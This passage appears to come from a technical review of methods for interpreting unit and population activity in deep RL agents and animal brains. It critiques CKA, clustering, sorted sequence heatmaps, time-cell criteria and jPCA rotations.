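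The core's low scores are also hard to interpret. A constant shift in activity between tasks can't explain them, because CKA subtracts each task's average. But core activity changes more slowly than many movements do, so the core's average activity during a quick turn, for example, depends on what else was happening at the time. Its similarity matrix might therefore differ even between two sets of trials from the same task. Splitting one task's trials in half and comparing the halves would show how much of the difference between tasks is due to the tasks themselves.

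Scores for different pairs of tasks are not strictly comparable either, because small samples inflate CKA and some pairs share fewer behaviours than others. Comparing layers on the same pair of tasks is safer.

### Do small networks have to share?

Networks with a single policy layer encoded behaviour much more similarly across tasks than deeper networks did. Merel and colleagues suggest that a network with less computational capacity must rely on a smaller representation that all the tasks share.

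If scarcity forces networks to share, a network with plenty of units should share less. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) tested this in recurrent networks trained on simpler tasks. In one task, the network had to remember the direction of a stimulus and then respond in that direction. In the other, it had to respond in the opposite direction. The researchers gradually changed the input signal that specified the task from one task's value to the other's. At each step, they located the network's fixed points, which are states where its activity does not change. The fixed points that stored the remembered direction formed a ring, and both tasks used the same ring.

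Driscoll and colleagues then trained networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise in the inputs or the units. To their surprise, these networks still shared fixed points between tasks. They conclude that limited resources are not the cause of the sharing.

Similarity between tasks seems to matter more. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. Activity for four of the tasks fell into largely overlapping subspaces (a subspace is a set of directions in the space of population activity). The fifth task required memory because it presented the options one after another, and its activity lay in a subspace nearly at right angles to the others. The overlap varied with how similar the tasks' requirements were, while the number of available units stayed the same.

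None of this rules out an effect of capacity on the amount of sharing in the rodent. Driscoll and colleagues trained their networks on correct answers, without a body or rewards. But removing policy layers from the rodent changes more than its capacity. The one remaining layer has to control the body directly. Fast movement matters most near the output, and it is also what the tasks have most in common. Agents with one layer may also move more uniformly. A fairer test would keep a single policy layer and vary the number of units in it. Without that test, the cause of the difference between architectures remains unclear.

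### Past and future position in ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues grouped units by decoder weight. Each position decoder for their foraging agent has two weights per recurrent unit, one for each coordinate. They compared the weights for past and future positions unit by unit, at offsets of 20 and 50 steps. Many units had large weights in both decoders, but the overlap was smaller at the longer offset. The groups were more clearly separated in agents with pruned connections. The researchers call them "overlapping but functionally modular".

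Overlap at short offsets is expected because an agent can't get far in 20 steps, so both decoders can rely on the units that encode its current position.

The divergence at 50 steps is more interesting, but it may not reflect separate groups of units. The hidden state contains less information about more distant positions, so chance patterns in the recording have more influence on the fitted weights. The past and future decoders could therefore rely on different units even if the agent used the same units for both. Fitting two decoders for the same offset on different sets of episodes would test this. If their weights differed as much as those of the past and future decoders, the divergence would be little evidence for two groups.

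Pruning may well encourage real separation. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes task-selective groups of connections in sparse networks that learned five related arithmetic rules, such as $a+b$ and $ab$. To find the groups, the researchers silenced individual weights and measured the change in the output for each rule. Keeping the connections selected for one rule preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and reduced it on the others. The pattern recurred in independently trained networks. These networks had no memory, so they are only a loose guide to the ForageWorld agent. Still, silencing weights gives stronger evidence than decoder weights do, because it measures what the connections do.

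The past and future groups also depend on the auxiliary loss for position, because without it there would have been no meaningful decoder weights to compare.

### Units that encode action values

Makino followed groups of units through learning. The agents had two simple tasks, modelled on tasks for mice: move to a reward zone in the centre of an arena, and lick to get a reward. They then had to combine the two by moving to a small target at the bottom of the arena and licking there. Makino trained six agents from different seeds with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the policy for staying varied as well as for succeeding. The critic had three hidden layers of 256 units and estimated each action's expected return, or action value, $Q(s,a)$.

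Makino selected units by how well their responses matched the action values. In the movement task, one kind of unit was most active in places with high value. Another kind responded to a combination of place and direction, and its preference among directions matched their action values in the places where it was most active. Makino included a unit only if it matched the action values better than shuffled data did, at a 5% significance level after correction for the number of tests. Makino measured the tuning to place by feeding the network 100,000 random states and actions. Without this precaution, a unit might seem to change its tuning only because the trained agent visits different places.

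The share of these units grew with learning in both tasks (P < 0.001 for each). Some growth was almost inevitable because the critic's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer. As that output comes to match the action values, some units are likely to match them too. The groups were still fairly small, making up 11.3% of all units for movement and 14.0% for licking when Makino later silenced them. Silencing them slowed learning of the combined task.

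In the mouse data, the share of cells encoding movement values rose from 1.27% to 5.11%, but the share expected by chance also rose, from 0.60% to 2.97%. Makino calculated chance by combining place tuning and direction tuning at random, so it rises when more cells have either kind. More than half of the increase would therefore be expected by chance. The share was well above chance at both stages, but the fourfold rise exaggerates the change unless each stage is compared with its own chance level.

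What happened in the combined task matters more for the idea of a subpopulation. Makino started the new critic as the average of the two old ones:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Q_{\text{move}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{lick}}(s,a)\right]$$

At first, the units for movement values and licking values stayed mostly in their original halves of the network. Further training sent a single error signal through both halves, and the two kinds of unit gradually became mixed. Early in this training, 22.2% of units were active in both the centre and the bottom of the arena, the high-value places of the two original tasks. Only 11.1% were expected by chance, and such units had been rare in the original tasks. A label like "movement-value unit" therefore applies to a unit at one stage of training and can become misleading as the agent learns something new.

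### Real divisions or a continuum

All these methods produce groups, but a researcher can divide any population into groups, even one whose units vary smoothly. Neuroscientists say a cell has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of variables. If most units in a population have mixed selectivity, the boundary of a group may only reflect where the researcher set the cut-off.

In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach a hidden goal in a simple maze. A pink wall blocked a shortcut in some episodes and was absent in others. For each of the 64 units in an agent's recurrent layer, they mapped average activity across the maze. Some maps were smooth and easy to interpret, with high activity in a corner or corridor, while others were patchy. They then pooled the maps from all agents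 and all stages of training and used k-means to sort them into 12 clusters, a number they chose themselves. Each cluster's average map was much clearer than many of the individual maps in it. Some average maps showed high activity in the corridor, others at its entrance or in the corner with the goal. Every cluster contained units ranging from consistent to noisy.

The clear average maps don't show that the units fall into 12 types, or into any types at all. K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, and averaging many noisy maps will usually produce a smooth one. The clusters came in pairs, each roughly the other with its sign reversed, but we would also expect this from dividing a continuous, symmetrical cloud of maps. Repeated runs found similar features, but they all used the same data. Because the clusters pooled units from many agents, none of them was a group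 of units working together inside a single network.

Liu and Borisyuk also ran a population analysis that doesn't require grouping units. They took moments before the agent entered the corridor and measured the distance between the 64-number activity patterns recorded on the way to the shortcut and those recorded on the way to the ordinary entrance. The distance grew over training as agents learned to use the shortcut. It also grew when every agent received the same recorded sequence of actions, and so saw the same things, which means changed behaviour alone doesn't explain the growth. They interpret the separation as a representation of the planned route. Part of it may instead reflect the direction the agent is facing, which often differs between the two routes.

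They also selected units by their response to the pink wall. These "landmark" units contributed more than other units to separating the two routes, even in episodes without the wall.

Whether units form distinct groups depends partly on how the network is built. In 2019, neuroscientists trained a recurrent network on 20 cognitive tasks and found clusters of units that specialised in particular kinds of computation. For each unit and each pair of tasks, they compared the variance of its activity in task 1, $V_1$, with its variance in task 2, $V_2$:

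$$\frac{V_1 - V_2}{V_1 + V_2}$$

A score near 1 or −1 means the unit is active mainly in one task, and a score near 0 means it is equally active in both. In networks whose units can only have positive activity, the scores often formed two distinct peaks, near 1 and −1. In networks with the tanh function, which allows activity between −1 and 1, the scores mostly formed a single broad hump.

Driscoll and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A network can keep two computations from interfering by putting their activity patterns at right angles, so that multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. If activity can't be negative, no unit can be active in both patterns, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it can be negative, patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, and both units take part in both computations. They found similar clusters in tanh networks,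 but along directions that combined many units. They acknowledge that the cut-off for separating clusters was arbitrary and that they sometimes merged groups that could have been kept separate.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this by silencing parts of networks trained on 11 tasks of the same kind. They looked at two tasks that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. For each task, they looked for a part of the population whose silencing damaged only that task. Each part could be a set of units or a set of directions found by rotating the space of population activity. They used an index to score how selective the damage was.

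| | Units with only positive activity | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialised for one task | 74% | 30% |
| Index for groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Index for rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |

In the tanh networks, even a computer search for the best assignment of units to tasks scored only 0.08. These networks were still divided by task, but the division did not separate one group of units from another, and it was weaker than in the other networks. Saha and colleagues also specified which two tasks their method should separate, so the parts it found may not be the only or most natural way to divide the network.

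This matters for the rodent and the ForageWorld agent because their recurrent units can also take negative values, and groups of individual units are least reliable in this kind of network. A researcher can silence a direction in an agent's activity as easily as a unit, by rotating the activity, setting some coordinates to zero and rotating it back.

Animal neurons can't fire at negative rates, and some evidence suggests that their response properties are not mixed completely at random. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* described each recorded neuron in prefrontal and parietal cortex with 16 numbers, which gave its responses in four types of trial at four stages of a task. The researchers compared the distribution of these descriptions with a randomised version that had no preferred combinations, and both brain areas differed clearly from it (P < 0.001).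 This rules out one kind of random mixture, but a smooth continuum in which some response patterns are more common than others would also differ from the randomised version.

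## Units that fire in sequence

Units also differ in when they are active. In an activity sequence, they reach their peaks one after another during a movement or a delay. Neuroscientists have recorded such sequences in the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia. The review *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* gives the usual interpretation, which is that a brain could solve timing tasks by using how far the sequence has run as a measure of elapsed time. The virtual rodent's units fired in sequence between its two taps on the orb. Sequences are easy to find even in networks that are not keeping time, so this one does not show that the agent times the interval this way.

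### How sorting turns noise into a sequence

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an event that recurs, such as the first tap, and line up all the trials on it.
2. Average each unit's activity over the trials, moment by moment.
3. Rescale each unit's average, for example so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
4. Sort the units by the time of their peak and plot them as a heatmap, with one row per unit.

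If the units peak one after another, a bright diagonal runs across the heatmap.

Noise also produces a diagonal. Suppose 128 units have independent random activity, smoothed so that it changes gradually. Each unit's average still peaks somewhere, and sorting puts the peaks in order. Over 800 milliseconds, the peaks would be about 6 milliseconds apart, so the diagonal would have no visible gaps. Adding trials makes the averaged noise smaller, but this doesn't help much because the third step stretches it back to full size.

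This is a case of what *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select or arrange something and then to draw a conclusion about it. The remedy is to find the order from half the trials and plot the other half in that order. Noise peaks at unrelated times in the two halves, so its diagonal disappears, while that of a real sequence remains. Zhang and Zador (2023), for example, plotted neurons' activity on odd-numbered trials in the order of their peaks on even-numbered ones. *Two-photon calcium imaging of the medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus* quantified the comparison by randomly splitting the trials in half 1,000 times and correlating the cells' peak times between the halves, so that a perfectly repeatable sequence would score 1.

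Another safeguard is to build surrogate data by shifting each unit's recording in time by a random amount. This keeps the smoothness of the unit's activity but breaks its link to the event. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* did this with recordings from rats that had to remember something over a delay. In the shifted data, the order in which units peaked during 10-second delays did not correlate significantly with the order during 5-second delays.

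Surrogate data are also needed to interpret measures of how sequential a recording is. The ridge-to-background ratio divides a unit's mean activity near its peak by its mean activity at other times. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* combines this ratio with the entropy of the peak times, which is high when peaks are spread evenly over the interval:

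$$\text{sequentiality} = H(\text{peak times}) + \text{mean of } \log(\text{ridge-to-background ratio})$$

Noise scores fairly well on both terms, since its peaks are spread out and every peak is by definition higher than its surroundings. Another problem is that units in agents like the rodent can have negative activity. The average outside the peak can then be near zero or negative, which makes the ratio meaningless unless the researcher first rescales the activity.

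Self-sorted heatmaps are still common. *SpikingGamma* (2026) places one from a trained spiking network beside one from rat time cells and describes the patterns as similar. Sorting alone would produce a diagonal in both heatmaps. Later responses are also broader in both, which is more informative.

### The rodent's sequences

Merel and colleagues plotted all 128 units in each of the rodent's layers during the two-tap task, sorted by peak time. In both the core and the policy layers, the peaks were spread evenly across the interval between the taps. The plots show how far each unit's activity was from its own average in either direction, so a unit can "peak" when its activity is unusually low. This makes sense for units whose activity can be negative, but a neuroscientist would use a stricter definition for a cell that fires.

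This plot alone is weak evidence of a sequence, because its rows are ordered by the same activity it shows. The even tiling doesn't strengthen the evidence, since random peaks would also be spread out.

The evidence for running is much better. Policy units peaked in largely the same order during a stride in all four tasks. Merel and colleagues showed this by taking the order of the units from one task and using it to plot the activity in each of the others. Sorting does not by itself produce a diagonal when the order comes from the maze and the activity from the corridor. This is a harder test than splitting the trials of one task, because the order must also hold across tasks. The team also reports policy sequences during jumping and spinning, but without this test.

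The best check on the sequence between taps is a measurement that doesn't involve sorting the units. Merel and colleagues aligned the repetitions on the second tap and measured how much each unit in the final policy layer varied across them. Variability was lower between the taps than before or after. If the units had been fluctuating at random, it would have been just as high between the taps. Low variability alone doesn't establish an order, because a unit with constant activity would also have it. But if a unit's average activity rises and falls and the variability around that average is small, the unit must rise and fall at roughly the same time in each repetition. The variability plots cover only the final policy layer. For the core, the evidence for the two-tap sequence is the self-sorted plot and the team's general statement that the sequences repeated reliably.

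Merel and colleagues compare this drop to a well-known finding that animals' neurons become less variable when a stimulus or task begins. They suggest that variability may fall when precise behaviour is useful. Some of the drop may have a simpler explanation. The units have no noise of their own, so their activity varies mainly with the body's position and the surroundings. The agent always has a forepaw on an orb at the second tap, but a few seconds earlier it might have been running, turning or searching. Activity would therefore vary less near the tap even if precision did not help the agent.

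The agent's movements between taps also make it hard to tell what the sequence of unit activity in the two-tap task is for. Merel and colleagues found seeds that relied on stereotyped rears or spinning jumps in this task, and sensory input from the body reaches both the core and the policy throughout. The units may peak in order because the limbs move in order. The agent may then be timing the interval with its body, and the sequence would follow from the movement. Testing whether the sequence itself keeps time or only follows from movement would require an agent that has to wait without moving.

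### Time cells and ramping cells in agents without bodies

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, studied agents of this kind. Each had a recurrent layer of 128 LSTM units, followed by an ordinary layer whose output fed both a policy and a value estimate. The team trained 50 agents from different seeds on each of two tasks:

- In the duration task, the agent received two stimuli, one after the other, each lasting between 10 and 40 time steps, with a 20-step delay between them. It then had to choose the longer one.
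- In the memory task, the agent received a "left" or "right" stimulus, waited 40 steps without any input, and then had to choose the opposite side. It had no need to know how long it had waited.

The agents learned both tasks almost perfectly. The researchers then froze the weights, recorded 5,000 episodes and averaged each unit's activity at each time step to get its tuning curve. They used criteria from a study of rats to look for the two kinds of cell that neuroscientists associate with timing.

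A ramping cell is a unit whose tuning curve is close to a straight line, rising or falling. Its correlation with time must be at least 0.9 in size and statistically significant. A time cell is a unit whose activity is concentrated at particular moments. The measure for this is temporal information:

$$I = \sum_t p(t)\,\lambda(t)\,\log_2\frac{\lambda(t)}{\bar\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the unit's average activity at time $t$, $\bar\lambda$ is its average over the whole interval, and $p(t)$ is the share of the recording spent at time $t$. A unit with constant activity scores zero. To qualify, a unit had to score higher than 99% of shuffled curves, which the researchers made by shifting each episode's activity by a random number of steps before averaging. If a unit qualified as a ramping cell, they subtracted the straight line first, so it could count as both. Every candidate also had to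 have similar tuning curves on odd and even trials.

Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks. The number of time cells was similar, but there were more ramping cells in the duration task, which required timing. Peaks were more common early in the interval, and later ones were broader, as they are in animals. The two tasks aren't fully comparable, because the recordings of the duration task include periods with a stimulus, while those of the memory task cover only the empty delay.

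### Why untrained networks pass the test

Lin and colleagues also applied the criteria to untrained networks. In both tasks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell and none qualified as a ramping cell.

This happens because splitting the trials in half rules out noise, and the network has almost none. Its units are noiseless, it receives no input during the delay, and the researchers reset its hidden state after every trial. Its activity therefore follows nearly the same path each time the same stimulus appears, so any change that follows the stimulus will repeat in both halves of the trials.

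A unit whose activity starts at 1 and halves at every step of a 40-step delay easily passes as a time cell. Such a unit is realistic, since an LSTM with small random weights keeps roughly half of its cell state from one step to the next. Its average activity is 0.05, and its temporal information is about 0.17. Shifting each of 5,000 episodes by a random amount and averaging them gives an almost flat curve, with temporal information of around 0.0001. But the unit's activity is below 0.001 after ten steps, so it would be useless for telling the twentieth step from the thirtieth. It isn't a ramping cell, because its activity drops steeply and then levels off, and its correlation with time is only about −0.46.

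The same reasoning applies to any network whose state changes in a repeatable way after an event. Whether the state settles towards rest, oscillates or follows a complicated path, the network's units will tend to peak at different times. As Lin and colleagues put it, sorting the units by peak time is "bound to result in a sequence". A decoder could read the elapsed time from these changes whether or not the network used that information.

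Benchmarks for detecting time cells don't measure how well a method separates a clock from a drift. Ananthamurthy and Bhalla (2023), in *Synthetic Data Resource and Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms*, generated 567 artificial recordings in which they knew which cells were time cells. Most of the methods they tested classified over 80% of cells correctly. But the other cells in these recordings were active only at random times, so the benchmark measures how well a method separates repeatable activity from random activity.

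Ramping cells are more informative than time cells because they appeared only after training. Time cells might also be informative if researchers measured how training changed them instead of only counting them. *A geometric framework*, for example, found that a trained recurrent network scored higher on its sequentiality measure than an untrained one (p < 0.017). In either case, the relevant baseline is an untrained network, which Merel and colleagues did not report for the rodent.

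### Separate networks for value and policy

If the memory task requires no timing, something else must have produced its ramping cells. Lin and colleagues suspected the value estimate. To find out, they gave the agent two separate recurrent networks, one for value and one for policy, with no shared units. Many seeds failed to learn the memory task with this design. In those that succeeded, the two networks behaved very differently during the delay:

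| | Value network | Policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Typical activity | Single peaks and ramps | Oscillations |
| Ramping cells | Common | Almost none |
| Correlation between a unit's tuning curves after "left" and "right" stimuli | Close to 1 for almost all units | Negative for most units |

The value network carried little information about the stimulus because it didn't need any. The agent can expect the same reward whichever side it has to remember. What matters for value is how far away the reward is. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the team used, a reward 40 steps away is worth about 67% of an immediate one, and its value rises to 100% over the delay in almost a straight line. A unit that follows value closely will therefore qualify as a ramping cell. (The paper's formula for the return adds up past rewards, which is probably a misprint, since the text describes value as expected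 future reward.)

The policy network, by contrast, has to remember the side but not the time, and most of its units responded differently to the two stimuli. Some still qualified as time cells, though their tuning did not resemble that of the time cells in the value network or the original agents.

This is good evidence that learning to estimate value produces ramps, although it comes only from the seeds that learned the task. Because the rodent's core learns only from errors in its value estimate, the evidence also gives reason to expect slow, orderly changes in the core as a reward approaches, whether or not the agent uses them to time its taps.

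### Time, memory and place

In the agents with one shared network, sequences could hold a memory of the stimulus. Units peaked in a different order after "left" than after "right", and a decoder could recover the stimulus throughout the delay. The researchers then changed the task so that "left" was always the correct answer. Time cells and ramping cells still appeared, but their order was almost the same for both stimuli, and decoding fell to chance by the end of the delay. So these agents develop sequences just as readily when the task doesn't require them to remember the stimulus.

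Elapsed time was easy to decode from the agents, but it didn't explain their mistakes. In the duration task, a linear decoder fitted to correct trials recovered elapsed time equally well on incorrect ones. If the agents had made mistakes because they represented time inaccurately, the decoder should have made larger errors on those trials. The mistakes could still have come from a later step, such as remembering the first duration or comparing it with the second, so this doesn't prove that the agents ignore the time signal. Lin and colleagues also found that disabling time cells and ramping cells did no more damage than disabling randomly chosen units.

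The experiment most relevant to the rodent is a version of the memory task in which the agent could move around a triangular arena during the delay. Units were again reliably tuned to time. But when the researchers randomised one variable at a time in their information measure, only randomising location made a significant difference (p = 0.00001, compared with 0.117 for time and 0.144 for the stimulus). If an agent follows similar paths on every trial, a unit tuned to a place will also be active at a consistent time.

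The result for the stimulus is odd, because the agent needed to remember it. Perhaps the measure wasn't sensitive enough, in which case it may also have missed information about time. Or perhaps the agent remembered the side by standing in a particular place, much as the rodent may keep time by making a particular movement.

### Sequences that exist before learning

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, applied the same criteria to agents with a different kind of memory. In a state space model, each unit's next state is its current state multiplied by a fixed complex number, plus any new input. Without input, a unit's state can rotate at its own constant speed, and the researchers show that this rotation can look like either a time cell or a ramping cell. The agents had to pick the longest of three stimuli, and ten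 of them averaged 88.1% correct. During the delays, 21.0% of units were time cells and 61.8% were ramping cells.

Lu and colleagues compared networks with random initial weights to networks initialized with HiPPO, which chooses the weights so that the state stores a compressed history of the input. The HiPPO networks had orderly sequences before any training, and training hardly changed the parameters that produced them. The randomly initialized networks had no discernible sequence even after training, but they reached comparable accuracy, so the task did not require one.

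Sequences may still be useful. When the researchers froze the recurrent and input weights and trained only the output, the HiPPO networks reached 50.4% and the random ones reached 34.1%, which is close to chance for three options. HiPPO networks also recovered better when the delays became much longer. But HiPPO was designed to preserve history, and its sequences are one consequence of that design, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the sequences.

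Some of the paper's other claims have the same sorting problem. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues lengthened the delay from 30 to 100 steps and report that the sequence expanded to cover it. They sorted the units again for the longer delay, and note that a unit's position in one order did not match its position in the other. In another experiment, agents counted laps, and the sequence "reliably re-emerged" in every lap, but the researchers sorted the units separately for each lap. The heatmaps from both experiments would show a diagonal even if the order had changed completely. Plotting every lap with the units in their first-lap order would have tested whether the same sequence re-emerged.

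Accurate timing does not require a sequence in animals either. *Neural Sequences as an Optimal Dynamical Regime for the Readout of Time* (2020) compared the striatum and premotor cortex of mice performing a timing task. Activity was more sequential in the striatum, but standard decoders recovered time equally well from both areas.

### The same dispute in rats and mice

Researchers also dispute whether animals use time cells for memory. Yuan, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state*, trained rats to alternate between left and right turns in a maze, with a delay of 10 or 30 seconds before each choice. Rats need the hippocampus for this task. The rats in the study chose correctly on 85% to 93% of trials, depending on the condition, and did about as well after the long delay as after the short one.

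With a 10-second delay, the sorted cells seemed to tile the whole interval, and the later ones had broader peaks. The researchers then plotted the same cells in the same order for the 30-second delay. The early cells peaked at about the same time as before, but most of the later cells switched on after about 5 seconds and kept firing until the end. The sequence lasted only the first few seconds, while the rats remembered for much longer.

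The sequence didn't contain the relevant memory either. During the delay, between 4.7% and 5.7% of cells distinguished left-turn from right-turn trials, about the 5% expected by chance. The same test detected a difference in 50% to 60% of cells once the rat reached the part of the maze where the two routes separate. Rats with less training had many more time cells, but these didn't distinguish the turns either. Yuan and colleagues conclude that time cells do not support this kind of memory. They did not silence the cells, so they showed only that the recorded cells carried no detectable information about the turn, but this is still strong evidence that the sequence doesn't store it.

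Two months later, Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing*. Mice had to remember an odour during a delay, which was usually 2.5 seconds for one odour and 5 seconds for the other. Each odour triggered its own sequence in the hippocampus, and the sequences were consistent between odd and even trials. The cells' activity also reflected the expected delay. Of the cells in the short-delay sequence that peaked in the first 3.5 seconds of a trial, 11.2% peaked in the last half second of that period, just before the second odour was due. For the long-delay sequence, the figure was 2.0%. When a delay was unexpectedly long, the mice's accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 80.8%.

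The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The delays in the mouse experiment lasted at most 5 seconds, about as long as the sequences in the rats. The odour also predicted the delay, so the mice had a reason to link the memory to a time. The sequences in Lin and colleagues' agents also depended on the task, encoding the stimulus only when the agent had to remember it.

A sequence that still appears when the units are sorted using separate data shows that activity is ordered and repeatable, but not that the agent uses it to keep time. The rodent's two-tap task accepts a second tap that comes slightly early or late, so a first step would be to compare those trials. If the sequence times the tap, it should run faster when the tap comes early. A faster movement would also speed up the sequence, so the decisive experiment would be to push the activity ahead to a later point in the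 sequence and see whether the rodent taps too soon.

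## How population activity moves over time

An activity sequence is a path through a space with one axis per unit. The point representing the layer's activity moves first along the axes of the units that are active early, then along those of the units that are active later. Researchers can study this path without aligning trials to an event such as the first tap, by estimating where the point tends to go next from each location.

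### Vector fields

Activity with 128 axes can't be plotted directly, so the usual first step is PCA. The first two principal components give a flat map on which each dot is the activity at one moment. Merel and colleagues divided such maps of the virtual rodent's activity into a grid. They averaged the activity's rate of change over the moments in each square and drew each average as an arrow, which produced a vector field. For the two-tap task, the arrows followed circular paths in both the core and the final policy layer.

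A vector field summarises where the state went, not the rule that moves it. Two moments in the same square may be far apart along the other 126 directions, and the agent may be seeing different things. If the state moves left on half its visits to a square and right on the other half, at the same speed, the average arrow has zero length and the square looks like a resting point, although the state never rests there.

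### How jPCA finds rotations

Mark Churchland and colleagues introduced jPCA in 2012, in a study of monkeys reaching for targets. Suppose PCA has reduced the activity to six components. Let $X$ have one row for each moment and one column for each component, and let $\dot X$ hold the rates of change. jPCA finds the matrix $M$ that best fits

$$\dot X = XM, \qquad M^{\mathsf T} = -M$$

The second condition makes $M$ skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. For a state $x$, written as a row, the velocity is $xM$, and its dot product with the state is $xMx^{\mathsf T}$. This is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, $xM^{\mathsf T}x^{\mathsf T}$. Since $M^{\mathsf T} = -M$, it also equals its own negative and must be zero. The velocity is therefore always at right angles to the state, so the only motion possible is rotation around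 the origin at a constant distance.

In two dimensions, the fit has just one free number, $\omega$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \omega \\ -\omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \dot x_1 = -\omega x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = \omega x_1$$

The solution $(r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t)$ traces a circle. The eigenvalues of $M$ are $i\omega$ and $-i\omega$, and their magnitude is the rotation speed in radians per second. Dividing by $2\pi$ converts it to turns per second. For example, a rotation at 4.5 Hz has a speed of $2\pi \times 4.5 \approx 28.3$ radians per second.

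With six components, $M$ has 15 free entries and three pairs of imaginary eigenvalues. Each pair defines a plane in which the fitted state rotates at a speed set by that pair. The planes are usually ranked by speed, so the first has the fastest rotation but may not contain the most activity.

jPCA returns three planes whatever the data look like. To judge whether the rotation is real, researchers calculate $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\dot X$ that the fit explains. They often compare it with the $R^2$ of a fit in which $M$ can be any matrix, and which can therefore also describe growth and decay.

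### The rodent's rotations

Merel and colleagues applied jPCA to the first six principal components of each layer, one task at a time. Rotations were slower in the core than in the policy layers, and individual planes accounted for a large share of the variation in activity. The team then matched the planes to what the agent was doing:

| | Core | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-tap, fastest plane | Approach to reward | Phase of running |
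| Two-tap, second plane | Switches between running to the orb and tapping it | Phase of the two-tap sequence |
| Maze forage, first two planes | Reaching an orb; discovering new orbs | Phase of running and similar details of movement |

The difference in rotation speed adds little to the earlier frequency analysis. Core units typically complete one cycle in 1 to 10 seconds, or about 0.6 to 6 radians per second, while a plane that turns once per galloping stride has to rotate at 25 to 31 radians per second.

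The matches with behaviour are more informative, but the team shows them in videos and gives no figures for their strength. The core's match with reward is roughly what we would expect from its training, since value rises as the agent approaches an orb and drops once it has the reward. The state would only move back and forth along a line if all the units rose and fell together, but it goes round a loop once per orb if some lead and others lag.

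Merel and colleagues propose that the core turns sensory information into a signal about context, which pushes the policy onto one path or another. The rotations fit this account, but they would also fit others in which the core has much less influence.

Before rotations were found in the rodent, *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2018) applied jPCA to a movement controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. The controller's activity rotated at the same frequency for every target, but the starting phase and size of the rotation depended on the target.

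### Why a repeating sequence traces a circle

The rodent's units also peak in sequence, and Merel and colleagues suggest that the rotations are probably a signature of those sequences. The connection is easy to derive. Suppose a layer has $N$ units that all oscillate at the same speed, with their phases $\phi_i$ spread evenly round the cycle:

$$a_i(t) = \cos(\omega t - \phi_i) = \cos\phi_i \cos\omega t + \sin\phi_i \sin\omega t$$

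Let $u$ be the list of all the $\cos\phi_i$ and $v$ the list of all the $\sin\phi_i$. The whole population is then

$$a(t) = u\cos\omega t + v\sin\omega t$$

The units' joint activity stays in the plane of $u$ and $v$, however many units there are. Because the phases are evenly spread, $u$ and $v$ are at right angles and both have length $\sqrt{N/2}$. The path is therefore a circle, with a radius of 8 for a layer of 128 units. jPCA would fit it with an $R^2$ of 1 and return the speed $\omega$. The path would usually be an ellipse if the phases were unevenly spread, and a straight line if they were all the same.

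This calculation does not depend on where the activity comes from. It gives the same circle whether the units drive one another through recurrent connections or have no connections to one another and each copy a different sensor on a running body.

Neuroscientists sometimes use this relation to follow a sequence. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* describes slow sequences in a brain area next to the hippocampus, where the population activity lies on a ring. The researchers projected the activity onto its first two principal components and used the angle of the resulting point as a clock:

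$$\varphi(t) = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{PC2}(t)}{\mathrm{PC1}(t)}\right)$$

The angle went around the circle once during each sequence, so it measures how far a sequence has run without any assumption about what drives it.

### Rotation as a by-product of sequences

Churchland and colleagues had made a stronger claim about motor cortex, that rotations reveal a dynamical system that generates movement. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues reanalysed the original data from 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* (2019). They found that the neurons' activity peaked in roughly the same order whichever reach the monkey made.

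They then simulated 218 neurons that had nothing in common with motor cortex except this order. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity one millisecond after the previous neuron, with a random size in each condition. jPCA found circles in this data, but only after a correction. The circles disappeared when all the neurons peaked at once.

The correction was necessary because standard jPCA first subtracts each neuron's average response over all conditions. Churchland and colleagues included this step to remove any pattern that is the same for every movement. If a sequence runs identically in every condition, only noise remains after the subtraction. But when Lebedev and colleagues started the same sequence later in half of the conditions, the circles reappeared. The subtraction therefore only partly answers the objection, because small differences in timing between conditions are enough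 to produce circles.

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) had also produced rotations from a consistent sequence in a simulation, but they concluded that a dynamical system explains reaching activity better than the tuning of single neurons does. Lebedev and colleagues object that some of the altered datasets in that study may have been unsuitable for jPCA. If so, jPCA's failure to find circles in them would mean little.

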